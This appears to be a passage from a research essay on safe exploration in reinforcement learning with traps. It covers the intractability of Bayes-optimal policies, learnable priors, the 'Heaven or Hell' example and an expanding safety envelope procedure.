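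Finding a Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses, so no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP. The agent has to plan for everything it might learn, and two possible observations per step give more than a million sequences after 20 steps. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian methods because even computing the posterior is intractable without strong assumptions.

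Some priors with traps are learnable because the agent can learn about the danger safely. Suppose Heaven or Hell had a third action, "look", that gives no reward, keeps the agent at the start and reveals which environment it is in. An agent that looks first and then goes to heaven has a regret of 1 however long it runs. A Bayes-optimal agent also has vanishing average regret on any learnable prior, because no other algorithm can have a higher expected reward under that prior. If the prior is uniform over N environments, the agent's regret in any one of them is at most N times its mean regret across all of them, so its average regret vanishes in each environment too.

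Checking whether a given prior is learnable is also NP-hard in general. One proposal is to look for priors that allow a particular kind of safe exploration, called an expanding safety envelope. Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe in each state if the hypothesis is true, including at least one that is optimal in the long run. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It takes random actions, but only those that are safe under every hypothesis it has not yet excluded.
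2. It learns how the environment behaves in the region where it settles, and excludes the hypotheses that predicted something else.
3. It adds any actions that are safe under all the remaining hypotheses and repeats the process.

In Heaven or Hell with the extra action, only "look" is safe under both hypotheses at first. Looking rules out one hypothesis, and the action that leads to heaven then becomes safe too. Without "look", no action is safe at the start and the method fails. Kosoy's delegating agent applies much the same test, but it can turn to its adviser when no action passes.

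Checking in advance whether this procedure will work for a given prior is feasible, unlike checking learnability in general. It is less clear what regret bounds the procedure would allow, or how to find the most probable set of hypotheses for which it succeeds. The same idea might help in environments without traps, where regret bounds usually depend on the worst mistake the agent could make. For an agent with a horizon of a thousand steps, a mistake that takes a million steps to undo is as bad as a trap. The agent could be optimistic where errors are easy to correct and pessimistic where they are hard to correct, whereas standard algorithms are optimistic everywhere.
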